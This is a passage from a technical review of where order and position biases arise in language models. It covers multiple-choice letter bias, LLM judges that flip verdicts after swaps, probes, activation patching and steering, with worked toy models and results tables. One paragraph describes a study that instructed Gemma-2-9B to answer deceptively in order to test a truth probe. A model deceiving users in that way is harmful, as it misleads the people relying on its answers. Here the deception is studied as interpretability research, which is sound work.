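Using the logit lens, Li and Gao traced the preference for A mainly to late feed-forward layers, the tenth of 12 in the smallest model and the 35th of 36 in GPT-2 Large. They found individual vectors in these layers that raise the score of A. When they applied the output matrix to the main vector in GPT-2 Large, the highest-scoring tokens included "A", "An" and "Aim". Some late attention heads also contributed by attending more to the letter A than to the correct letter.

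This is evidence for a readout-level bias if the cut point comes before those layers. It doesn't establish whether the bias is towards the letter A or the first position, because A was always first. The vectors favour A as a word, but being first in the list may be what activates them. Moving the letters alone would have distinguished the two.

Li and Gao's attempted repair shows that these vectors can control which letter the model gives, but not that GPT-2 had chosen the right option and misreported it. They edited each vector by subtracting the output matrix's row for A and adding eight times the row for another letter, which by their formula is the correct one. The smallest GPT-2 then answered 100% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but the edit itself had supplied the answers.

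### Assigning a bias to one of the two steps

If we put the cut point between the choice and the letter, a bias in which option the model chooses is representation-level, and a bias in finding that option's letter is readout-level. The belief value is then the model's evaluation of each option, or the option it ranks highest, with options identified by their content.

Researchers need to identify the winning option by its content because the model encodes it by position. If "heat" moves from first to second place and the model still chooses it, the encoded winner changes from "first" to "second". A researcher who compared those codes would mistake a stable choice for a changed belief. The comparison would also miss the bias of a model that always chooses the first option, because its code would stay the same in every order while its choice changed from "heat" to "electrical".

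We don't yet know whether any particular model's bias affects its choice of an option or the letter that reports it. Wong and colleagues say that they didn't evaluate position bias. Mueller and colleagues excluded questions that a model answered wrongly, and Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly, so both left out many of the cases in which a bias changes the answer. Li and Gao did select biased answers, but they had no separate measure of which option GPT-2 preferred.

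Wong and colleagues' probes could help settle this for a model like Phi-3-mini, but their paper describes the training target both as the correct option and as the option the model selects. These differ when a bias produces a wrong answer. One solution is to train the probe on questions the model answers correctly in every order, where the correct, selected and reported options are all the same, and then apply it to questions where the model's answer changes with the order.

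The winner recorded after the last option had little effect on the answer, so it would be safer to probe a state where inserting a different position changes the letter, such as the last token in the middle layers. Suppose the radiator question lists "electrical" as A and "heat" as B, and the model answers A. If the state encodes the second position, the model chose "heat" and then made an error in finding its letter. If it encodes the first, order had already affected the choice.

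## When a model judging two responses changes its verdict after a swap, where does the error enter?

A model judging which of two responses is better is answering a two-option multiple-choice question, so order could again affect either its choice or only the label it reports. A position flip occurs when the judge prefers a different response after a swap. If neither verdict is a tie, the judge picked the same slot both times. It may have evaluated the responses differently in the two orders, or evaluated them the same way and then favoured a slot.

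Judges differ greatly in how strongly they favour a slot. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of chatbot replies in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first slot was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Like the pooled bias in multiple-choice tests, this distance depends on both how often a model flips and how one-sided its flips are. Ignoring ties, Qwen3 8B must have flipped on at least 38% of pairs, and on more if its flips didn't all favour the same slot. Gemini may have flipped rarely, or often but about equally in both directions.

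The bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a distance of only 0.041 in that test. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever summary was in second position both before and after the swap 794 times, and whichever was in first position both times only once.

### Reading the verdict too early

Some flips depend on how researchers obtain the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small judge models to answer with a single character and read each verdict in two ways. The forced read compared the two labels' scores at the first generated token, even if the judge would have started with another word. For the generated verdict, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary, and took the verdict from the text.

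Three Qwen3 judges often ignored the instruction and would have started their answers with something other than a label. On 924 pairs where this happened, swapping the responses changed the forced-read verdict 89.7% of the time and the generated verdict 47.5% of the time. In 827 of the 829 forced-read flips, the judge's scores favoured the first slot in both orders.

Both methods start from the same hidden states at the end of the prompt. If we put the cut point there, the difference between 89.7% and 47.5% must come from what happens afterwards. This is evidence of a readout bias, in which a judge without a verdict defaults to the first slot. It isn't conclusive, because the belief value could have differed between orders at the end of the prompt, and the judge could have corrected it by comparing the responses again as it wrote.

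The problem hardly shows in accuracy, which differed between the two methods by less than one percentage point in seven of ten combinations of judge, test and labels. A flipped pair always contributes one right verdict and one wrong one, and the generated verdicts were also near chance on the pairs where the judge hadn't started with a label.

Lukassen and colleagues found a similar contrast with decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing anything. In all eight they tested, swapping the responses changed clearly more verdicts than chance would, up to 24 in 100, although the prompt told the models to ignore order. The 2026 language models, which explained their verdicts, hardly reacted to the swap. Two of the decision models were built on Qwen3.8-27B, also one of those language models. But they differed from it in training, request format and output, and Lukassen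 and colleagues say their design cannot show which difference brought the bias back.

The evidence for a readout problem is stronger when the answer format changes than when the order does. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five open models in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They traced which connections affected the answers and found that both formats used the same components in the middle and late layers, followed by separate components for each format. They conclude that the shared components produce a stable judgment and that the later ones distort it.

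This conclusion doesn't directly apply to order effects. Both orders of a pair use the same answer format, so they presumably pass through the same output components. A position bias could arise in those components or in the shared components before them.

### A probe that beats the judge's verdict

In *Opening LLM Judges*, the largest study of what judges encode, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information it needs or has it but doesn't express it. The study covers 14 datasets and 64 open-weight evaluators with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. The main experiments used 50 judges that compare two responses. The other evaluators were nine reward models, which score each response separately, and five very large models.

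In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the response that looks better is the worse one. The judges' verdicts on these pairs agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time, and averaging over both orders reduced agreement to 45.6%. A probe on the same judges' hidden states agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

Length could explain much of the probe's success, because always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore retrained the probe after removing the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. It still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict scored 48.2%. Beyond the surface features measured, the hidden states evidently contained information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect. In *Improving Preference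 Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), Maiya, Liu and colleagues had already found that probes could recover preferences better than generated judgments could.

However, this gap is weak evidence about order effects. The judges did worse than chance even after averaging over both orders, which cancelled any fixed preference for one position. Their remaining errors mostly reflect a preference for longer or more polished responses.

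Removing one bias can lower accuracy. Suppose a judge favours longer responses and the worse response is longer, so that the log-odds for the better one are −0.5 before any position effect. Suppose also that the first position adds 1 in favour of whichever response is there. The log-odds for the better response are then +0.5 when it comes first, because the position bias outweighs the length bias, and −1.5 when it comes second, so the judge is right half the time. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the position bias but leaves the length bias, which gives −0.5 and a verdict that is always wrong.

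The same distinction appears in all eight benchmarks with paired responses. In the table, "length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier given only the response lengths. One probe used the verdict scores from the logit lens at each layer, and the other used the hidden states. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Average of both orders | Probe, logit-lens scores | Probe, hidden states |
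|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

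On the last four benchmarks, where length predicts the label poorly, averaging over both orders improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Beyond that, the probe on logit-lens scores changed accuracy by −1.9 to +1.4 points, and the probe on hidden states by −2.7 to +3.9. The average gain across the four was less than one point for either probe. The probes' advantage over the original verdict was larger on benchmarks where length alone predicted the label more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for the logit-lens probe. When judges scored one response at a time, with no order to swap, probes did no better than the judges' own scores.

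Averaging therefore corrected nearly as much error as a probe could when position was the main removable error. This would happen whether position had distorted the judge's preference or only the verdict it gave.

The probes couldn't have separated these cases because they combined the judge's states from both orders into one prediction per pair, so they couldn't show whether the encoded preference changed with the swap. They also didn't read a general signal of quality, since a probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2 without retraining.

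### Changing the judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on the activations of 41 judges. In one experiment, they ran each pair in both orders and copied the hidden state at the position that produces the verdict from the swapped run into the original run. They tried this at ten depths and recorded the earliest at which the copied state changed the verdict for more than half the pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the network. The logit lens first showed the final verdict at 91%. In a model with 40 layers, these depths correspond to about layers 23 and 36.

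In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch worked at an earlier depth than the lens. The state in the middle of the network therefore contained information that later layers could turn into a verdict, although the output matrix couldn't yet decode it. The exact depth is uncertain because each judge's estimate rests on only 8 to 12 pairs, and the tested depths are several layers apart.

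The figure of 0.58 doesn't show where position bias enters. When a judge changes its verdict after a swap, it picks the same slot in both runs, so both runs end with the same label. Copying the final layer's state from one run to the other then changes nothing, and we have little reason to expect copying an earlier state to change anything either. The patch should change the verdict mainly when the judge prefers the same response in both orders, because its label then differs between runs. The experiment therefore locates the winning slot mostly for pairs without an order effect.

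Switching off attention heads provides more direct evidence. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the heads by their effect on position bias and switched off the highest-ranked ones. This reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so their effect wasn't specific to one set of responses.

A few heads therefore account for a substantial part of the bias, but the experiment doesn't show what they do. A head could gather more information from the first response and make the judge rate it more highly. It could also carry the first slot's label to the output regardless of which response the judge had rated higher. Removing the head would reduce the bias in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to measure the encoded preference at a cut point after the head, with the head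 on and off.

Removing a bias also doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. When the researchers removed a set of directions that represented length from the hidden states, the measured length bias changed from 0.41 to −0.11, while agreement with the human labels stayed the same. The judges no longer favoured longer responses, but they still didn't use the preference that could be decoded with the probe.

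### Why attribution can point to the wrong layer

Direct logit attribution is a way to look for the source of a bias with less compute. It takes what each head or feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state, applies the output matrix to it, and measures how much it raises one label's score over the other's. This captures only a component's direct effect on the output. If a head in layer 18 changes what a feed-forward layer in layer 30 adds, the method attributes the resulting change in score to layer 30.

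Across the 41 judges, attribution scores correlated at only 0.31 with the effect of removing each component. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while removal had its greatest effect at layer 18. In a separate analysis, Mukherjee and Sitaram estimated that 82% of the biased effect was indirect.

Attribution favours components near the output, so a researcher who relied on it could mistake a bias that arises in the middle of the network for a readout effect. The same caution applies to Li and Gao's work, which used the logit lens to trace GPT-2's bias towards the letter A to late feed-forward layers. Those layers raise the score of A, but an earlier component may have caused them to.

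### Decodable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about information in a judge's hidden states. The information is decodable if a probe can predict it, has causal influence if changing it changes the verdict, and is used if the judge relied on it to reach its own verdict. Their probes establish the first claim and their interventions the second, but they say they haven't established the third.

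Information that can be decoded from a model's hidden state may have little influence on its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a state may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, to find which features the probe relied on.

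They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features on only the probe list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. So the probe-only features had some effect, but a large weight in the probe was a poor guide to a feature's effect on the answer.

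Influence also differs from use, and the difference is easy to state for order effects. Take again the difference $\delta$ between the states in the two orders and a direction $u$ at the cut point, here of length one. Let $c$ be the change in the verdict's log-odds for each unit that the state moves along $u$. For small changes, this direction contributes about

$$c\,(u\cdot\delta)$$

to the order effect. A probe can show that $u\cdot\delta$ isn't zero, and an intervention can show that $c$ isn't zero. The direction explains the order effect only if their product accounts for much of the change in the verdict.

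Suppose that moving the state by 10 units along $u$ changes the log-odds by 2 nats, so $c=0.2$. If swapping the responses moves the state by only 0.5 units along $u$, this direction contributes just 0.1 nats to the order effect, even though it can influence the verdict. If the swap changes the log-odds by 1 nat in total, the other 90% of the order effect must come from elsewhere.

### Steering judges along bias directions

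*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how judges respond to prestige, verbosity, majority opinion, citations, tone, claims of careful revision and the author's social identity. These seven biases don't include position, which couldn't be tested because the judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10.

The researchers made biased versions of each answer, for example by adding that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. In three open models, they compared the final token's hidden states for the original and biased versions and estimated a common direction $v$ for each type of bias. They then changed the state at one layer:

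$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ gave a clean answer a score like that of a biased version, and a negative $\alpha$ returned a biased answer's score close to its original value. Random directions of equal length shifted the scores by at most a tenth as much. A direction from a different type of bias had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one, but the matching direction was still 2 to 2.5 times as strong. Each type of bias therefore has a partly distinct direction, though the directions may also share a component that lowers the score.

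Xu and colleagues call this a representation-level account because the bias is visible in the hidden states. The representation-level explanation of order effects makes a stronger claim, since it requires a difference in the belief value at a stated cut point. Their strongest intervention, for majority opinion, was at layer 31, and the study's main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers. An intervention so close to the output might change the score without changing the judge's evaluation of the answer. The researchers claim only that moving the hidden states along these directions is sufficient to change scores, not that the judge normally produces its bias this way.

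In Mukherjee and Sitaram's steering experiments, moving states along directions for position, length and other attributes changed about 67% of verdicts. But the experimenter chooses how far to move the state, so the move could be much larger than the difference a real swap produces. Comparing the size of the move with $u\cdot\delta$ for swapped pairs would show how much of the actual order effect the position direction explains.

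### Predicting a flip from one order

*Will the Judge Flip?* used probes to predict, from a single order of the two responses, whether a judge's verdict would flip when they were swapped. The study used 534 pairs from JudgeBench. Each judge wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before its verdict, and the probe received a hidden state from just before the verdict. The baseline combined the confidence score with the scores of the two labels, the lengths of the responses and the judge's choice.

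| Judge | Pairs that flipped | AUC, baseline | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 |

The probes also worked on 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench without retraining, with AUCs from 0.685 to 0.853, so they detected something more general than the topics of the JudgeBench questions.

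As a control, the researchers ran the same order again on 100 pairs. No verdict changed, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge. This rules out random variation as the source of the flips, which is expected because the judge always generates its most probable token. But other changes, such as rewording the instructions, might also flip many of the same verdicts, so the probe may partly detect comparisons that are easy to disturb in any way.

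It can be possible to predict when a verdict will flip without knowing where the bias arises. Suppose the judge's log-odds for response A are $m$ without any position effect, and coming first adds 1 nat to a response's log-odds. The log-odds for A are then $m+1$ when A comes first and $m-1$ when it comes second, so the verdict flips whenever $m$ lies between −1 and 1.

If the bias is representation-level, the state in the first order encodes $m+1$, and the verdict flips when that value is between 0 and 2. If the bias is readout-level, the state encodes $m$, and the verdict flips when that value is between −1 and 1. A suitable probe could predict every flip in either case by learning the corresponding range.

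Close decisions probably explain part of the real probes' success. In Lukassen and colleagues' decision models, irrelevant changes, including swaps, reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude two tests in which even confident verdicts changed. But the probes in the flip study did better than a baseline that included the gap between the label scores, so they may also have detected how strongly position affects a particular pair. That sensitivity could again arise before or after the cut point.

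Finding the cause requires the hidden states from both orders. A researcher could adapt the probe test suggested for multiple-choice questions by training the probe on response pairs that get the same verdict in both orders, then testing it on pairs whose verdict flips. The researcher would need to probe the state before the written reasoning as well as just before the verdict, because by the later point the judge may already have named its preferred response in the text.

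## What does moving activations from one order to another show?

Comparing hidden states from two evidence orders can show that the encoded belief differs, but not that the difference causes the order effect. To show causation, a researcher has to change only the encoded belief. Activation patching makes this possible by copying an activation from a run with one order (the donor) into a run with the other (the recipient).

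### Swapping only the belief value

The researcher runs the model on both orders and records the hidden state at the cut point. The cut point should be at a token after the evidence, such as the last token of the question, because that token has the same position in both prompts. If the belief value is $b=u\cdot h$ and $u$ has length one, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_{\text{recipient}}+(b_{\text{donor}}-b_{\text{recipient}})\,u$$

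This gives the recipient the donor's belief value and keeps the rest of its state. The later layers then finish the run. If the answer changes to the donor's answer, the difference in belief accounts for the order effect. If the answer doesn't change, the bias probably arises after the cut point.

In the three toy models with items of +2 and −2, the recipient run has the positive item first, and every model answers +1. The donor run has the negative item first, and every model answers −1. The table gives the recipient's answer after each of three patches. We assume that Model 2's hidden state records which side came first, and that Model 3 gets this information from the text.

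| | Belief value only | Rest of the state only | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Model 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Model 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Swapping the belief value reverses Model 1's answer. In Models 2 and 3, the swap replaces 0 with 0, so nothing changes. This patch therefore distinguishes Model 1 from Model 3, which is impossible from their answers alone.

Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose a model's belief value is $x_1+0.8\,x_2$ and its readout adds 0.6 towards the side that came first. It answers +1 in one order and −1 in the other. The swap changes its belief value from +0.4 to −0.4 and its answer from +1 to +0.2. The answer moves 40% of the way to the donor's answer of −1, so 40% of the order effect is representation-level.

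### Why an unchanged answer needs a second test

If the patch leaves the answer unchanged, that could mean that the two orders produce the same belief value, or that the patch missed the belief. To tell these apart, the researcher needs a donor prompt known to produce a different belief, such as one with the same order but stronger evidence. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of how models learn from examples in the prompt, chose its pairs of prompts so that a successful patch would always change the answer.

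The recipient's predicted answer can differ from the donor's. Suppose the donor has items of +4 and −2, with the positive item first. In Model 3, the donor's belief value is 1.5 and its answer is 3. The recipient should take on the belief value of 1.5 but still add its own order bias of 1, which gives an answer of 2.5.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applied this rule to spatial problems in a multimodal model. In one example, the donor's intermediate value was 12 and its final answer was 11, while the recipient still had to add 3 to its own intermediate value. A successful transfer would give 12 + 3 = 15. None of the 384 patches produced the predicted answer, although 13 answers changed. If a patch between evidence orders failed this kind of check, we could learn nothing from an unchanged answer about where the order effect arises.

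### Patches that carry the answer or the order

A patch near the end of the network can transfer the finished answer instead of the belief, and all three toy models would then give the donor's answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) show how much the depth of a patch matters. They gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, beer came first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee. The donor story reversed the characters' order and changed the drinks, so its correct answer, tea, came first.

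When the researchers copied the last token's state after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model usually answered "beer", which was not the answer in either run. At those layers, the state encoded the drink's position as first, and the model retrieved the drink in that position from the recipient's story.

A pointer of this kind could hide an order effect, as the position of the winning option can in multiple-choice questions. If a model always follows the first document, its pointer is the same in both orders, so swapping it changes nothing. The order effect then looks like a readout effect even though the model has already made its choice. A donor in which the model follows the second document would reveal this. If the recipient then follows its own second document, the state holds a position.

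Reversing the question is a good way to check whether a patch carried a finished answer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen used sixteen reports on whether an item was open or closed, and asked either whether more reports indicated open than closed or whether more indicated closed than open. If the donor has the first question and answers "yes", a recipient with the second question should answer "no" if the patch carried the donor's belief. If the recipient answers "yes", the patch probably carried the word itself.

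Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that a pointer to a word fails if the recipient's text doesn't contain that word, while a finished answer would still work. Two orders of the same documents contain the same words, so this check needs a separate recipient prompt without the word.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that copying the whole state may transfer several properties at once. In the table, copying the whole state makes Models 1 and 2 look the same, because it transfers both the belief value and the record of which side came first. Swapping the belief value in one test and the rest of the state in another distinguishes the two models.

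### When later layers go back to the text

Later layers still have access to the recipient's text after the patch, so they can recompute the belief and overwrite the donor's value. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found signs of this in Ouro, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers in several loops. Patching one digit of an arithmetic answer at the end of the second loop produced the intended digit in 33% of cases, while in about two thirds the later loops restored the recipient's own digit.

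A follow-up on word problems tested whether the model keeps a running total at the end of a sentence such as "Her friend gave her 13 more stickers." Replacing the whole state at every token in the last part of the sentence changed 0.1% of answers, while replacing it at the number changed 91%. The model read the number from that token, so replacing the state at the end of the sentence couldn't show whether a running total had formed there.

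To keep the later layers from rereading the evidence, researchers can block their attention to it and repeat the swap. If the answer follows the donor only when the evidence is blocked, the model had been recovering its own belief from the text. Blocking can change the answer by itself, so this run should be compared with one that has the same block but no swap. The swap should also cover every token that holds part of the belief, because inserting beliefs in the flight study worked much better at 32 tokens than at four.

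### Artificial states and the wrong direction

Patching combines parts of two runs into a state that the model might never produce on its own. Laubrock treats a transfer above 100% or below 0% as a sign that the hybrid lies outside the range of the two models it came from. When he pushed states along a chosen direction, he also recorded how often the result stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the values for real texts. An order swap has the advantage of moving the state only as far as reordering did, whereas studies that steer judges along a bias direction have to choose the distance.

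*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes several controls that would transfer directly to order effects. The researchers chose the layers and positions on 128 calibration questions and then tested them on 512 others. They compared each patch with a random change of equal size, and also replaced activations with themselves, which should leave the answer unchanged. They patched in both directions and calculated

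$$T=\frac{\text{forward effect}-\text{reverse effect}}{2}$$

Suppose the swap moves Model 1's answer by −2 in one direction and +2 in the other, but the disturbance adds 0.5 each time. The measured effects are then −1.5 and +2.5, and $T$ is still −2.

Laubrock found that results for the same unpatched prompts differed by up to 0.10 nats between two types of graphics processor, so he compared each patched run only with unpatched runs on the same hardware.

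The direction $u$ usually comes from a probe, and the model may not use that direction. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found that a combination of two numbers could be decoded at one position, but the patches gave no clear sign that Ouro used it there to write its answer.

For order effects, the biased state $h=(y+z,\,z)$ from the discussion of probes is the worst case. A probe trained on both orders learns to subtract $z$, so its value is the same in both orders. The swap then changes nothing, although the model's own belief value, $y+z$, is biased. If stronger evidence raises the correct log-odds by 2 and the order stays the same, the patch changes the first component by +1 and the second by −1, so the answer rises by 1 instead of 2. Training the probe on one order would avoid this particular error. One could also choose directions by their effect on the answer, as Prakash and colleagues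 did when they trained a mask to select the parts of the state that produced the predicted output.

### The closest existing experiment

No published study appears to have swapped an isolated belief value between two orders of the same evidence. The closest is Li, Khargonekar and Shen's work on Pythia-410M. For their four comparisons between orders of the letters B and C, they selected small sets of attention heads and replaced these heads' outputs at the last token with the average outputs from the other order. If $\Delta$ is the order effect and $\Gamma$ is the change that the patch produces, their score is

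$$\text{match}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

A patch scores 1 if it reproduces the whole order effect and 0 if it has no effect. Patches to the selected heads scored between 0.65 and 0.88, while patches to random heads from the same layers scored below 0.09. Setting the selected heads' outputs to zero removed 60 to 84% of the order effect. Most of the effect therefore passes through a few heads that write to the last token.

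These outputs may contain a summary of the evidence, a preference for one of the two answer words, or both, but they aren't a belief value. The task also had no correct answer, so it is unclear what the model would have a belief about. Three of the four arrangements used a single fixed string for each count, so the result rests on very few inputs. Li, Khargonekar and Shen say that future work still needs to separate how the model combines evidence from how the answer is read out.

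Order also affected how strongly the model responded to the evidence. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 out of 200 changed the answer by 0.24 nats when the Bs came first and by 1.97 nats when the Cs came first. One head accounted for most of the smaller change, and 12 heads together accounted for about two thirds of the larger one.

In another experiment on the effect of the counts, the researchers patched either where selected heads attended or what they copied from there. In three of the four arrangements, patching the copied content reproduced 85 to 92% of the effect, and patching the attention reproduced 12 to 35%. Patching the two separately would also be useful for evidence orders, because it would show whether the model weighs the items differently (if the attention transfers the order effect) or the items' own hidden states have changed (if the content does).

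### Changing what the model knows about position

Researchers can also alter the model's record of position, instead of moving the belief, and see whether the bias shrinks. Yu, Jiang and colleagues tried this in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (2024) with Mistral-7B, which had to find one of 50 key-value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they prevented the relevant pair from attending to anything before it, so that its states would resemble those of the first pair in the list. Attention to the pair rose in layers 15 to 20, and accuracy improved. Attention to pairs in the middle came close to the level for pairs at the start.

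The researchers hadn't changed the mask or the positional encoding in those later layers, so the early layers must have written something into the hidden states that affected later attention. Information about position is a likely candidate, but the restriction also stopped the pair's tokens from mixing with earlier text, which may have made their content easier to retrieve.

Yu and colleagues then looked for single channels, or entries of the hidden state, whose values rose or fell steadily along the text. They scaled one of these channels only where it affected the last token's attention weights. This improved performance by up to 15.2% on a test of retrieval from different positions. They had chosen the channel and scaling factor based on results from 100 retrieval examples, so the gain partly reflects tuning.

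This suggests that stored position information changes how the last token gathers evidence. That would be a readout effect if the cut point between state and readout is at the key-value pairs, provided the pairs' content is the same in every position, but the effect is already part of the state if the cut point is at the last token after layer 20.

### Removing a misleading cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used a similar patch to study why models abandon correct answers. They added a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded which answers changed. They reran the prompt with the cue, but set the outputs of selected heads at the last token to the values they had without it. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring eight heads in this way reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers across four types of cue. Restoring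 random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

The patch worked even though the cue was still in the text, so much of the cue's influence must pass through a few heads as the model prepares its answer. But the run without the cue always ended in the correct answer, and some of the selected heads were in late layers. The patched outputs could therefore have restored the model's belief about the options or only supplied the correct letter.

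Gupta and colleagues also exchanged attention patterns between two training stages of the same model. Exchanging them in six middle layers moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other stage's level. The first controls were less clear, because some random sets of layers in one model, which included a layer with an important head, moved the effect by up to 74%. New random sets without that layer or the other relevant ones all moved it by less than 30%. To use this method on two evidence orders, a researcher would have to rearrange the attention weights so that each stayed with its document.

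### Swapping states between two framings

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model two prompts for the same multiple-choice question, one asking for the correct option and the other for the incorrect ones. Both prompts ended in an untrained marker token at the same position, and the researchers swapped that token's whole states between the prompts over a range of layers. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap, in percent. Overlap is the number of questions answered correctly under both prompts divided by the number answered correctly under at least one.

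| Model and test | Asked for correct option | Asked for incorrect options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

The swapped states affected the answers. Their content mattered, because replacing them with zeros or random values disrupted the responses much more than swapping did. Every accuracy after the swap was higher than either framing had achieved without it. If the swap had transferred each prompt's decisions to the other, the two accuracies would have changed places and the overlap would have stayed the same. The hybrid may have combined information from both prompts, much as averaging does.

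Gao and colleagues conclude only that the states are relevant to behaviour. An order study that reported better agreement after a swap would support no stronger conclusion. It should also report, for each question, whether the recipient's answer changed to match the donor's.

### Comparing input tokens with output tokens

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating representation from readout in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They asked models from three families for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The instruction came before the text, came after it, or was replaced by four solved examples. They then used probes to try to decode the correct judgment from the models' internal states, separately over the text and over the output.

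Across the three kinds of prompt, accuracy varied by at most 0.7 points either way for the text probes and 2.2 points for the output probes. The output probes' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the models' own accuracy, compared with −0.15 for the text probes. Moving the instruction from before the text to after it changed 23% of the answers. Since the text probes could still decode the judgment about equally well, most of that effect seems to arise after the model has processed the text, which favours the readout-level explanation for this kind of reordering.

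The researchers also blocked attention to the instruction. Accuracy fell by 4 points when they blocked it only from the text tokens. It fell by 58 points when they blocked it from all later tokens, although the probes lost only 0.8 points on the text and 3 on the output. The 58-point fall is less informative than its size suggests, because it must have taken accuracy from about 66% to around 8%, far below the 50% that guessing "yes" or "no" would give. The models had evidently stopped giving valid answers, as we would expect if they no longer had information about the task.

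Reordering evidence is a harder case than moving an instruction, because the causal mask lets the second document's states depend on the first. A researcher could still use Waldis and colleagues' method to compare the states over the same document when it comes first and when it comes second. As in the flight study, equal probe accuracy wouldn't be enough. The decoded values would have to match, and swapping them between runs would have to leave the answer unchanged.

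## What changes when evidence arrives over several turns or the model reasons in writing?

When a model answers in a single pass, the readout follows the belief value. In a conversation, the model's answer becomes part of the next prompt, so a bias in the readout at one turn can change the belief value at the next. Written reasoning has the same effect within a single reply, because the model takes what it has already written as input for the next word.

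### How a readout bias becomes a difference in belief

Suppose a model reads two items of evidence worth +2 and −2, in either order, and states its log-odds. Like Model 2 of the toy models, it encodes the correct value of 0 in both orders, but its readout shifts the answer by 1 towards the side the first item favours. A third item worth +1 then arrives, and the model answers again, this time also counting half of its earlier answer as evidence.

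| | Positive item first | Negative item first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief value, first turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer, first turn | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Belief value, second turn | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Answer, second turn | +2.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

The correct belief value at the second turn is +1 in both orders. A researcher who examined only that turn would find that the belief values differ between the orders, and that swapping them moves the answer a third of the way to the other order's answer. The researcher could correctly call that third of the order effect representation-level at this cut point, but a readout bias one turn earlier caused it.

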